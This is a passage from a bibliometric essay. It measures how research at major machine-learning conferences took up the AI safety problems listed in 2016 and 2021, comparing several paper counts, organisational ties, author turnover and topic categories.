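| 2021–22 | 79 of 9,672 | 0.8% | 126 of 16,935 | 0.7% |
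| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 of 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% | 580 of 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |

The safety shares at the three conferences and at the ten never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. Both rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when they multiplied by about 2.7. The number of safety papers grew most a year later. The three conferences added 374 safety papers between 2024 and 2025, compared with 269 the year before, and the ten conferences added 702, compared with 420. But the conferences also grew by more than a third between 2024 and 2025, and the safety share rose more slowly than the year before.

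Both series also show that the conferences accepted little safety research before then. In 2022, six years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", only about 1% of papers at the three major conferences met the narrow definition. That definition leaves out much of the work on robustness and distributional shift, so the low share doesn't mean researchers had ignored the 2016 list. Neither series covers 2016 to 2018, so they can't show whether anything changed in the first years after the list appeared.

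The two counts aren't independent, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. About 59 percent of the papers in the larger corpus come from the three conferences that the smaller one covers. For those conferences, the totals of accepted papers are identical in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and the largest difference is 298 papers in 2021. This is good evidence that both teams collected nearly complete proceedings, but it also means that they largely classified the same abstracts, and both used DeepSeek models to do so.

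The two counts also use nearly the same categories. Both have a safety class subtitled "frontier & misalignment", and both group truthfulness, reliability and explainability together. Silva and Oduro's 19 safety subjects include all 17 from the other count, even obscure ones such as AI welfare, which has two papers in one count and one in the other. Two teams would be unlikely to arrive at such similar lists separately. One may have borrowed from the other, or both may have started from a common source. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their subjects from published research agendas, and they don't cite the three-conference count.

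The two counts may also include different papers despite their similar totals. In the smaller count, adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attacks, was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro put 56 percent of the 2020 safety papers under interpretability and the understanding of models. The extra conferences may explain some of this difference, but the two classifiers may also have used different definitions of safety and reached similar totals partly by luck. Matching the two datasets title by title would settle the question.

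### What broader definitions show

Silva and Oduro did make such a comparison with Roytburg and Miller, who ran a keyword search and then labelled papers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Silva and Oduro could match 4,317 of the 5,446 labelled papers from conferences that both studies cover by title.

The DeepSeek screen gave the same label as Roytburg and Miller to 81 percent of the ethics papers, but to only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety. It classified 31 percent of those safety papers as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and 10 percent as ethics.

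The main reason is that Roytburg and Miller based their broad definition on the 2021 problem list, so it includes robustness and uncertainty. Many of the papers that the screen moved to general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system avoids actions that its data barely cover. Someone interested in the 2016 problem of safe exploration might well want to count some of these papers.

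Agreement was lowest at NeurIPS, where it matters most for the question of recruitment. The DeepSeek screen put only 37 percent of the matched NeurIPS papers in either ethics or safety, compared with 97 percent at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

Roytburg and Miller's collection also misses many papers that the DeepSeek screen labelled as safety. Going by the percentages in the comparison, only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that the screen kept are among the matched papers. Title mismatches could explain at most 1,129 of the others. The rest fell outside Roytburg and Miller's keywords or the proceedings they collected. A keyword search can therefore miss narrow safety research even when the definition of safety is broad.

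Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has a third, still broader series. It uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. It covers the three major conferences, AAAI, and two of the ethics conferences. The last column below estimates the share of papers on responsible AI by dividing this count by the number of accepted papers that Silva and Oduro collected from the same six venues.

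| Year | Responsible-AI papers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | — |
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% |

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, but their share of accepted papers barely changed. Stanford HAI also reports that the share at the four general conferences has stayed at around 8 percent since 2019, apart from a fall at AAAI in 2025.

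The security and safety subtopic is the part of the series closest to the other two. It grew from 276 papers in 2023 to 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025. Its share of the same estimated totals rose from 3.2 percent to 4.4 percent, then fell to 4.0 percent. These shares support the jump between 2023 and 2024, but not the further rise in 2025 that both DeepSeek-based counts show.

The DeepSeek-based counts are probably more reliable for that last year. A model that processes the whole abstract can distinguish alignment with human values from the alignment of two images, and it can identify safety research that uses new terms. A keyword search can do neither unless someone keeps revising the list. But the Stanford HAI subtopic also includes ordinary computer security, so its share could have fallen even while narrow safety research kept growing.

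## What share of safety papers comes from outside the safety organisations?

In 2026, about five in six of the safety papers at ICLR and ICML had no visible tie to a safety organisation. In 2019, the same was true of four papers out of nine at the three major conferences. Both figures come from the three-conference count, whose compilers labelled papers as safety research and then searched their full texts for the institutions behind them.

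### Searching the papers for ties

The compilers listed safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, then searched for those names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgments. A keyword search alone produces false matches. For example, a paper that tests one of OpenAI's models may name the company in its abstract even though nobody at OpenAI worked on the paper. A language model therefore read every match and classified the name as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

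The model also assigned each paper a lead organisation. A company counted as the leader only if its own researchers led the work, so one DeepMind employee among several university authors wasn't enough. Fellowship programmes such as MATS got the credit even if their name appeared only in the acknowledgments, because fellows may list their university as their affiliation, as *What holds AI safety together* acknowledges.

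The compilers obtained the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, and about 600 of those, or 26 percent, had a confirmed tie. MATS led 48 papers, Mila (a large academic institute for machine learning in Montreal) led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, the most of any organisation, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Among charitable funders, authors credited Open Philanthropy most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

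Mila ranks so high partly because the compilers applied a looser rule to non-corporate organisations. They could list Mila as a paper's leader if a Mila member had co-written or mentored it, but they could not list DeepMind or Anthropic on the same basis. Treating all 46 of Mila's papers as having no tie would lower the share with a tie only from 26 to 24 percent.

### How the share changed

The compilers gave separate figures for 2019 and 2026. Subtracting these from the overall totals gives an estimate for 2020 to 2025, which is approximate because the total of 600 is rounded.

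| Period | Safety papers searched | With a tie | Without a tie | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 2020–25 | about 1,320 | about 445 | about 875 | about 66% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 954 | 150 | 804 | 84% |

Nine papers are too few to show much about the state of the field in 2019. Treated as a random sample of that year's safety research, they give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 27 to 81 percent for the share with a tie. Classification errors could matter as much as chance. If the model missed five safety papers by outsiders that year, the actual share with a tie was 5 of 14, or 36 percent, instead of 56 percent.

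The 2026 figure is much more precise. The same calculation for 150 of 954 papers gives an interval of about 14 to 18 percent, well below the 2019 range. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10 percent of ties, such as a mentor's credit deep in an appendix. Correcting for that adds about 17 papers and raises the share only from about 16 to 17 percent.

The compilers say the organisations' share shrank slightly, but their totals imply a steeper fall. Of the 1,320 papers from 2020 to 2025, 1,114 appeared in the last two years. If 56 percent of the other 206 had a tie to the organisations, as in 2019, then about 330 of the 1,114 did, or 30 percent. On that assumption, the share nearly halved in 2026. Even if all 206 earlier papers had a tie, which is very unlikely, the share for 2024 and 2025 would still have been about 21 percent.

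Such a steep fall in one year could be an artefact, but the absence of NeurIPS from the 2026 data can't explain much of it. If NeurIPS adds about 440 safety papers, some 270 of them (61 percent) would need a tie to bring the year's share back to 30 percent. That is about four times the rate at the other two conferences. Missed ties could explain the fall only if the compilers overlooked nearly half of them in 2026, instead of a tenth.

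An out-of-date list of organisations is harder to rule out. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted the field's organisations and full-time staff. It included the organisations its author could find that focused on the safety of human-level AI or contributed significantly to it, but a reader replied that dozens of groups doing at least some safety work were probably missing. If a new institute is missing from such a list, its staff are counted as outsiders, and the error grows in years when many institutes open.

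Safety papers with a tie to the organisations rose from about 0.2 percent of everything the three conferences accepted in 2019 to about 1.3 percent in 2026, assuming that the 45 safety papers whose texts the compilers couldn't retrieve resembled the rest. Safety papers without a tie went from 0.15 percent to about 7 percent, so outsiders account for nearly 7 of the 8 percentage points by which the safety share rose. Even if a quarter of the papers without a tie came from organisations missing from the list, outsiders would still account for most of the growth.

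### An earlier database that started from the organisations

The public database of research on the safety of transformative AI covers some of the years that the conference counts leave out. It lists about 360 formally published or preprinted works that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, and about 570 other items. Its compilers counted 17 safety organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and several university centres. They generally credited a paper to an organisation if an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or acknowledged its funding.

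The compilers gave totals for technical papers in two of those years.

| Year | Technical papers | From safety organisations | From elsewhere | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92 | 73 | 19 | 21% |
| 2020 | 82 | 50 | 32 | 39% |

The outside share almost doubled in a year, but about half of the increase came from a drop in the organisations' own output. If the organisations had produced 73 papers again in 2020, the outside share would have been 30 percent. The compilers couldn't explain the drop, and it lowered their confidence in the whole dataset. They suggested as possible causes the pandemic, a move from papers to blog posts, and delays before researchers report new publications to their employers. MIRI had also stopped publishing its research by default.

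Neither percentage is a fair estimate of outsiders' share, because the compilers aimed for complete coverage only of the safety organisations. They asked the organisations for lists of publications and collected references from review articles, so a paper by an unaffiliated researcher usually got in only if a review article cited it. The compilers left such papers out of most of their analysis because they thought their search for them would bias the results.

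Their definition of safety research also reduced the count of outside papers. They excluded a paper if someone would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. That rules out a mainstream researcher's paper on improving a classifier's robustness for ordinary engineering reasons, even though robustness was on the 2016 list. The rule suits the database's main purpose of helping donors assess organisations, but it leaves out many of the researchers the problem lists were meant to reach.

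The conference count starts from complete proceedings, so a paper by an unknown student is as likely to be included as one from DeepMind. Its outside share for 2019 is 44 percent, about twice the database's 21 percent. But the conference figure is based on only nine papers, and its interval runs from about 19 to 73 percent, so the two results are compatible.

### The dispute over who got in

Jacob Steinhardt complained that the database included AugMix but not a more cited paper by the same first author, on how classifiers handle corrupted images. He had a stake, having co-written the 2016 list and worked with some of the researchers he thought the compilers had overlooked. He said the selection favoured large organisations and probably hurt junior doctoral students most. He wrote that Aditi Raghunathan and Dan Hendrycks would be at or near the top of the database's citation rankings for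 most years if it included all their safety-relevant work.

One of the compilers agreed that the selection favoured safety organisations, but said that among those it seemed to favour small ones, because they tended to answer his emails. He had no easy way to track researchers without an affiliation and agreed that this was unfair to them. He and his co-compiler had tried following citations, but they found too few new papers to justify the hours it took, and neither had the technical training to recognise which citations were promising.

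Steinhardt's harder objection was that the database treated similar papers inconsistently. It covered DeepMind's research on adversarial robustness fairly fully but left out close equivalents from universities, such as the verification work of Zico Kolter's group. Verification means proving that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. Steinhardt argued that if the university papers didn't belong, about half of DeepMind's should go too, since some were follow-ups to the university work. The compiler agreed and said he would drop most of DeepMind's. That made Steinhardt less worried about unfairness to younger researchers, though the two still disagreed about which papers contributed to the safety of transformative AI.

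They disagreed about whether to judge a paper by its motivation or its results. Steinhardt thought that judging motivation encourages people to rely on an organisation's reputation. He asked the compiler to imagine a small group at MIRI working on verification with little attention from academics. He said the group's papers would surely qualify, while the university research didn't, even though many other academics had built on it. The compiler conceded that MIRI's authors would probably spell out the connection to transformative AI, which would either help a non-expert like him see it or mislead him into seeing one that wasn't there.

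If a compiler uses an institution's name to decide whether a borderline paper is about safety, that decision partly determines the measured share of safety papers from outside the safety organisations. The conference count avoided this problem because its compilers gave their classifier only titles and abstracts, and searched for organisations afterwards.

### Authors who appear only once

Outsiders who write safety papers may continue working on the subject or try it only once. Roytburg and Miller have the largest published set of authors relevant to this question, although they collected it to study the division between AI safety and AI ethics.

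They began with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, taken from surveys of the two fields, and tested them on 225 papers, a third each from safety, ethics and unrelated subjects. The keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates of 41 and 56 percent were far too high for a corpus in which most papers concern neither subject.

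Roytburg and Miller used a language model to filter the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword, keeping only those whose main topic was safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. To check the model, two annotators judged 120 of the cases themselves. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but this is probably the plain rate of agreement, without kappa's correction for chance, because 0.925 is exactly 111 divided by 120. The model's decisions matched one annotator's in 109 cases and the other's in 113.

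Only 4,564 authors (22 percent) had two or more papers in the corpus, and the other 16,126 had one. Among authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, 13 percent had two or more, but that figure is misleading because an author who writes a second paper has another chance to match an ethics keyword and move into the mixed category. In that category, 61 percent had at least two papers.

A rate of 78 percent for one-time authors could mean that most people's interest in safety and ethics was brief. But one-time authors are common in other fields too:

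- In *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026), a study of a conference on the use of data to improve education, 71 percent of the 2,033 authors had published there once.
- *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007) covers six years of the Society for Neuroscience's conference, the same length of time as Roytburg and Miller's corpus. About 60 percent of its authors attended only one meeting.
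- In *One for all and all for one* (2022), a study of the small conference series MECO, only about 15 percent of authors ever had more than one contribution.

Short careers explain much of this. Many papers have student authors who leave research after their degree, and the neuroscience analysts gave this explanation for their own figure. *How Many Is Too Many?*, a study of productivity across the sciences, also found that most scholars have very short publishing careers. A student who wrote one paper on reward hacking and then became a software engineer may have lost interest in research in general, not safety in particular.

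Turnover is also high across computer science. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked everyone who posted a computer-science paper to the field's main preprint server. Of about 156,000 authors active in 2021, 56 percent posted nothing there in 2025. Two-thirds of the authors active in 2025 had arrived since 2021. Roughly three-quarters of new arrivals between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. A one-time safety author may likewise be an experienced researcher who normally works on something else.

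Recent growth also produces one-time authors, because someone whose first paper appeared last year has had little time to publish another. At the education conference, 18 percent of the 574 authors who first appeared between 2023 and 2025 had already published again, compared with 33 percent of those who first appeared earlier. Safety research grew much faster than that conference, so an even larger proportion of safety authors are probably recent arrivals. Roytburg and Miller's data also included no papers from the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, where some of their one-time authors may have published a second paper.

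A better test would compare safety with another fast-growing subject at the same conferences, over the same years, using the same rules. If 78 percent of authors on that subject also appeared only once, the figure for safety and ethics would be unremarkable. Either way, a paper on a listed problem can count as uptake even if its author never returns to the subject.

### What the 83.1 percent figure measures

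Roytburg and Miller's most prominent finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the ethics community. This isn't evidence that safety researchers keep apart from mainstream machine learning. Silva and Oduro likewise describe the study as showing who is separated across the safety and ethics domains.

The figure measures homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of links in their co-authorship network that joined two people from the same community. They also report this share separately for links involving a safety author (73.5 percent) and links involving an ethics author (68.2 percent).

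It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but there is a simple explanation. A link between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both separate figures, yet the overall figure includes it only once. Suppose there are 100 links between safety authors. The separate percentages then imply 36 links between safety and ethics authors and 77 between ethics authors:

(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

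The numbers fit exactly without any links to mixed authors, even though mixed authors made up 51 percent of those with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. If they left mixed authors out, the 83.1 percent describes the gap between the most specialised members of each field and excludes the people most likely to bridge it.

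Measuring the distance between safety researchers and mainstream machine learning would require the roughly 96,000 conference papers that the filters removed. Researchers could then check whether safety authors' collaborators had published mostly on other subjects, and whether such collaborations became more common. Roytburg and Miller had already collected the proceedings, so much of the necessary data exists.

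### Unlisted authors and listed laboratories

In 2026, 84 percent of safety papers had no tie to a listed organisation, but this figure also doesn't measure the share written by mainstream researchers. Affiliations and acknowledgments show who employed and funded researchers, not why they chose a subject. Some authors without a tie are committed to AI safety, and some people at listed organisations are general machine-learning researchers.

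DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are on the list of safety organisations, but they employ many people who rarely work on safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each one among its authors' institutions. Companies produced the equivalent of 1,272 papers, of which 255, or 20 percent, concerned safety and reliability. Universities produced the equivalent of 3,140, of which 438, or 14 percent, were on those topics. If a researcher at one of the listed laboratories spent years making models faster and then wrote a paper on oversight, the conference count would treat that paper as coming from inside the safety organisations, even though it would be a good example of a mainstream researcher taking up a safety problem.

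DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appeared on safety papers 232 times. If each appearance was on a different paper and none of those papers had another tie, removing the three laboratories from the list would reduce the number of papers with a tie from about 600 to about 370, which is 16 percent of all safety papers since 2019. The real reduction would be smaller, since some of those papers also had a MATS fellow or a grant from Open Philanthropy.

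Some unlisted researchers have organised their careers around safety. In a 2020 essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a doctoral student guessed that perhaps a third of the committed safety community's work took place at universities. Some of that work would show up as a tie, through a listed university centre or a grant, but a student who read the 2016 list, changed thesis topic and relied on an ordinary university stipend would have no such tie.

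The essay's main argument was that headcounts of safety researchers overlooked a much larger group of academics whose ordinary research was useful for safety. It estimated the relevant share of academic AI research (SR) as follows:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes current systems safer. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. The author multiplied the result by an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI. He concluded that they might contribute as much as the committed community, even after he discounted each unit of their work by 80 percent.

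Every term in the formula contains SL, so the estimate depends on whether research on today's systems will help with far more powerful ones. If none of it does, the academic contribution is zero, however many academics there are. One reader who replied gave the essay about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right, and guessed that the committed community did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value, because the core problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. The essay's numbers were also guesses, as its author admitted.

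The essay gave Stanford's Center for AI Safety as an example of the overlap. The centre worked on many of the same problems as the committed community but did not mention human-level AI or alignment. A safety organisation must have a stated focus on advanced AI, so the centre might not qualify despite its name. Whether its staff count as mainstream depends on how literally whoever compiles the list applies that rule.

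No good estimate exists of how many unlisted authors are committed researchers, but the number would have to be large to change the overall result. After the correction for missed ties, about 167 of the 954 papers from 2026 came from safety organisations or the people they funded. If committed researchers with no tie wrote another 167, that would still leave 620 papers, or 65 percent, by people with neither a tie nor a special commitment to AI safety.

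## Which of the listed problems drew papers?

Scalable oversight is the only one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016 that has its own category in the recent conference counts. It accounts for 7 percent of the safety papers in the three-conference count and 5 percent in the ten-conference count. Interpretability, the largest category in both, was not one of the five. Distributional shift and safe exploration have also drawn papers, but the counts use a narrow definition of safety that probably excludes most of them.

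### Matching the problems to the categories

Two other studies sorted safety papers by subject. *AI safety* (2020), by Mislav Juric, Agneza Sandic and Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb, used a keyword search for each of several topics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, reviewed 383 papers and sorted them by the kind of risk each addresses.

The table compares the categories in all four studies with the problems on the 2016 and 2021 lists. A category is an exact match if it covers the same problem, sometimes under another name, and a loose match if it covers only part of the problem or mixes it with other work. These are judgement calls, because the categories and the listed problems have different boundaries. The names in brackets are the closest problems on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues.

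| Problem | List | Conference counts | 2020 keyword search | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (unintended consequences) | Both | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Reward hacking (proxy gaming) | Both | Loose: alignment training | Exact | Loose: undesirable behaviour |
| Scalable oversight | 2016 | Exact | Missing | Loose: lack of control enforcement |
| Safe exploration | 2016 | Missing | Exact | Exact |
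| Distributional shift (rare and extreme events) | Both | Missing | Exact | Exact: non-stationary distributions |
| Adversarial robustness | 2021 | Loose: adversarial robustness, red-teaming | Exact | Exact |
| Anomaly detection | 2021 | Loose: monitoring | Missing | Loose: noise and outliers |
| Honest, well-calibrated outputs | 2021 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Hidden functions and capabilities | 2021 | Loose: interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations | Loose: interpretability | Loose: lack of monitoring |
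| Learning human values | 2021 | Loose: alignment training | Loose: value alignment | Loose: lack of control enforcement |
| Acting on those values | 2021 | Loose: alignment training | Loose: value alignment | Loose: lack of control enforcement |
| Clarifying values | 2021 | Missing | Loose: AI ethics | Missing |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2021 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Better-informed decisions | 2021 | Missing | Missing | Missing |

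Researchers may be working on a problem that has no category of its own. Papers on it may be in other categories or outside the corpus, so readers can't tell from the category counts how many there are.

### What the conference papers are about

The next table gives the main subjects in the two conference counts.

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–26 | Share | Ten conferences, 2020–25 | Share |
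|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | 761 | 35% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | 398 | 18% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% | 127 | 6% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% | 422 | 19% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% | 124 | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% | 113 | 5% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% | 11 | 1% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% | 18 | 1% |
| All others | 159 | 7% | 208 | 10% |

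Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as people want) make up 72 percent of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed. In the three-conference count, the same subjects make up 60 percent.

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which both concern attacks on models, together make up 25 percent of safety papers in both counts. Adversarial robustness is the slightly larger subject in one count, while red-teaming is more than three times as large in the other. The classifiers probably divided papers between the two subjects differently, so figures for broad groups of subjects are more trustworthy than figures for single ones. When Silva and Oduro had a second model label 363 safety and ethics papers, it assigned the same broad group to 85 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.83. They don't report agreement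 for individual subjects.

Amodei and colleagues mentioned interpretability in 2016, but only in a short list of "related problems" near the end of their paper. The list included transparency (understanding what complicated systems are doing) and security (what a malicious adversary can do to a system). They called research on these topics urgent and promising, but did not include them among their five problems or suggest experiments. If interpretability belongs under transparency, and red-teaming and adversarial robustness under security, then 53 percent of the safety papers at the three conferences, and 60 percent at the ten, concern subjects that the 2016 paper left out of its five problems.

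In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues listed adversarial robustness as a problem in its own right but gave interpretability no heading of its own. They came closest under hidden model functionality, where they asked for tools to inspect models for backdoors and dangerous abilities, and suggested predicting a model's capabilities from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The conference category also includes research on how models represent things and reason in general, so only part of it addresses the 2021 list.

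Scalable oversight is the only 2016 problem that these counts measure directly, and its 164 papers are about one in 340 of all papers accepted at the three conferences. That count could be too low, because RLHF is relevant to the same problem and papers about it probably fall under alignment training. Adding all alignment training papers would raise scalable oversight's share of safety papers from 7 to 27 percent at the three conferences and from 5 to 23 percent at the ten. These figures are far too high, because not all work on RLHF concerns oversight, and Silva and Oduro group alignment training with unlearning, which makes a model forget something it has learned.

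The totals are also weak evidence about the first years after the 2016 list, since 91 percent of the safety papers in the three-conference count date from 2024 or later. Silva and Oduro found that papers on understanding models, nearly all of them on interpretability, fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, although their number rose from 19 to about 417. The share on attacking, constraining or evaluating models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents should reason, fell from 18 percent to 0.6 percent, but only because everything else grew, as it had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

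### Robustness research outside the safety class

Robustness was on both lists, but the narrow definition counts robustness work as reliability rather than safety when it concerns ordinary vision models instead of language models. The reliability class also includes methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that older agendas, such as the 2021 list, treated robustness as part of safety. They separated the two so that general gains in reliability would not inflate the safety count. This choice biases the figures against the problem lists, though it makes sense in a study of how researchers treat the most capable systems.

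A 2021 rating suggests that the excluded literature is large. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how much attention each of their 12 problems was receiving and placed adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. The three-conference count includes only 31 safety papers on all subjects for that year. The rating was a rough estimate, but a topic with at most 31 papers could hardly have been in the top ten, so most of the research on adversarial robustness must have been in other classes.

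Silva and Oduro's comparison with Roytburg and Miller's broader labels points to the same conclusion. Putting back the papers that the screen had moved to reliability would raise the number of matched safety papers from about 514 to about 1,100.

Many robustness papers would not be evidence that the lists attracted anyone. Researchers were already studying adversarial examples before 2016, and someone who makes a vision system more reliable may just want a better product. But a count that excludes all robustness papers also misses any researchers who took up the topic because a list suggested it.

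The rule about vision and language models may also exaggerate the growth of safety research. If a researcher published a paper on attacking image classifiers in 2019 and another on attacking language models in 2025, both could address the same problem from the 2021 list, but only the second would count as a safety paper. Some of the rise in safety papers could therefore come from researchers applying familiar robustness questions to a new kind of model.

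Distributional shift is hard to trace under any definition, because it has several technical vocabularies. Amodei and colleagues reviewed an approach called importance weighting. Suppose that a system's inputs *x* have the distribution *p*₀(*x*) in training and *p*\*(*x*) in use, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. One can then weight each training example by

*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

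so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. The method breaks down when the two distributions are far apart, because a few examples get enormous weights and the estimates become wildly unstable. A statistician who found a way around this would have made progress on a listed problem, perhaps in a paper whose abstract contained neither "safety" nor "distributional shift".

The safety counts leave out papers like that one and include hundreds on subjects that neither list named as a problem. Their totals could therefore be higher or lower than the actual amount of work on the listed problems.

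### The picture at the end of 2019

*AI safety* covers the first three years after the 2016 list, and its searches included three of the five problems by name. It is now mainly of historical interest, since its data stop in 2019, before most of the research on large language models. In January 2020, Juric and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published since 1985. They adjusted the search terms in Scopus until about 90 percent of a sample of the results looked relevant, then used the same terms in the other two databases.

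One study charted the yearly numbers for each problem and described the trends without stating totals. Interpretability and explainability contributed the most to the field's growth, and adversarial robustness also grew strongly. Distributional shift, safe exploration and reward hacking appeared to be emerging topics that would attract more work later, although the study also described safe exploration's growth as strong. Reward hacking was among the topics that received less attention. The study suggested that some organisations' decisions not to publish might explain part of the gap. It did not include searches for side effects or scalable oversight.

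The search terms may account for some of this ranking:

- For adversarial robustness, a paper only had to contain the phrase "adversarial examples".
- For safe exploration, it had to contain that phrase and "AI".
- For reward hacking, it had to contain "AI" and one of four terms: reward hacking, wireheading, reward tampering or reward gaming.
- For distributional shift, it had to contain that phrase, "artificial intelligence", and either "generalization" or "safety".

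The last search was much stricter than the first. Machine-learning papers about "domain adaptation" or "out-of-distribution detection" usually dealt with distributional shift, but the search would miss them unless they also used the required phrases. The low number of papers found for distributional shift therefore doesn't show that few people worked on it.

For interpretability, the search probably counted too many papers rather than too few. It accepted any paper that contained "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability" in any field of the database record, not just the title or abstract. The five journals with the most papers on technical safety published 1,039 of them, led by *Expert Systems with Applications* with 249. Common keywords in the corpus included classification (2,089 papers), decision trees (1,017) and fuzzy systems (929). For comparison, the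 three-conference count found nine safety papers in 2019. Juric and colleagues evidently collected a lot of ordinary applied research. Their 90 percent target shows that most of the papers they sampled were on the right topic, but not that the researchers were thinking about safety, let alone the 2016 list.

### Safe exploration in a broader review

Safe exploration is much more visible in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by snowball sampling, which follows citations outward from a few starting papers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was one of their 11 starting papers, so the snowball sampling favoured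 work connected to that paper, but this method supplied only 4 percent of the candidates.

They then rejected any paper that was not mainly about AI, did not include a clear need for safe AI in its stated motivation, or had results that applied only to one narrow field. That left 383 papers, about 14 percent of the candidates. The review appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh noted in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*. Kasirzadeh argued there that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who already repair today's brittle systems. The review's broad definition suits that argument, and the narrow definition suits Silva and Oduro's.

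To find the main themes, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts. Safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters. The others concerned the motives for safety research, supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), and adversarial attacks. Most studies in the reinforcement-learning cluster tested their methods in simulated environments, and many dealt with control under constraints. In a standard version of the problem, the researcher looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

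maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *c*ₜ is the cost of anything unsafe at that step, and *d* is the total cost that the designer will accept. For the 2016 paper's office robot, the reward might be the area of floor it cleans, and the cost might be the number of times its wet mop touches something electrical. The problem is called safe exploration if the limit applies during training as well as afterwards. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that safe exploration already had a sizeable literature.

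Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sort the 383 papers into eight types of risk. Unsafe exploration ranks fifth, adversarial attacks sixth and non-stationary distributions seventh. Non-stationary distributions ranks low partly because of how they divided the subject. The top-ranked type, noise and outliers, includes work that would fit equally well under distributional shift. One of its two example papers is the study of corrupted images whose absence from an earlier safety database led to Steinhardt's complaint.

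Noise and outliers ranked first even though every selected paper had to give a safety motive. This suggests that at least some people who study robustness see their work as safety research, so classifying all of it as reliability work goes too far. However, the ranking depends on the search, because "robust" was one of the required words and "interpretability" was not, which made robustness papers easier to find.

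The review doesn't show how many of the papers on safe exploration count as uptake. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to choose two examples for each type of risk, and one of the two for unsafe exploration is a benchmark paper that Amodei co-wrote. The paper advanced work on a listed problem, but Amodei was one of the people who had proposed that problem.

The number of papers per year rose at an increasing rate from 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume the spread of deep learning explains part of this rise, but did not compare the rise with the growth of AI research as a whole. Their search closed on November 1, 2023, just before the steepest increase in the conference counts.

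### Side effects and reward hacking

The evidence of uptake is weakest for side effects. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that side effects and reward hacking had been studied less than the other problems, so new work on them should have been easier to notice. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave unintended consequences their highest rating for neglect, meaning that leading conferences consistently published few papers on the subject. They gave the same rating to value clarification and to machine learning for cybersecurity. No study in the table has a category for side effects, so none can show whether the situation has improved since 2021.

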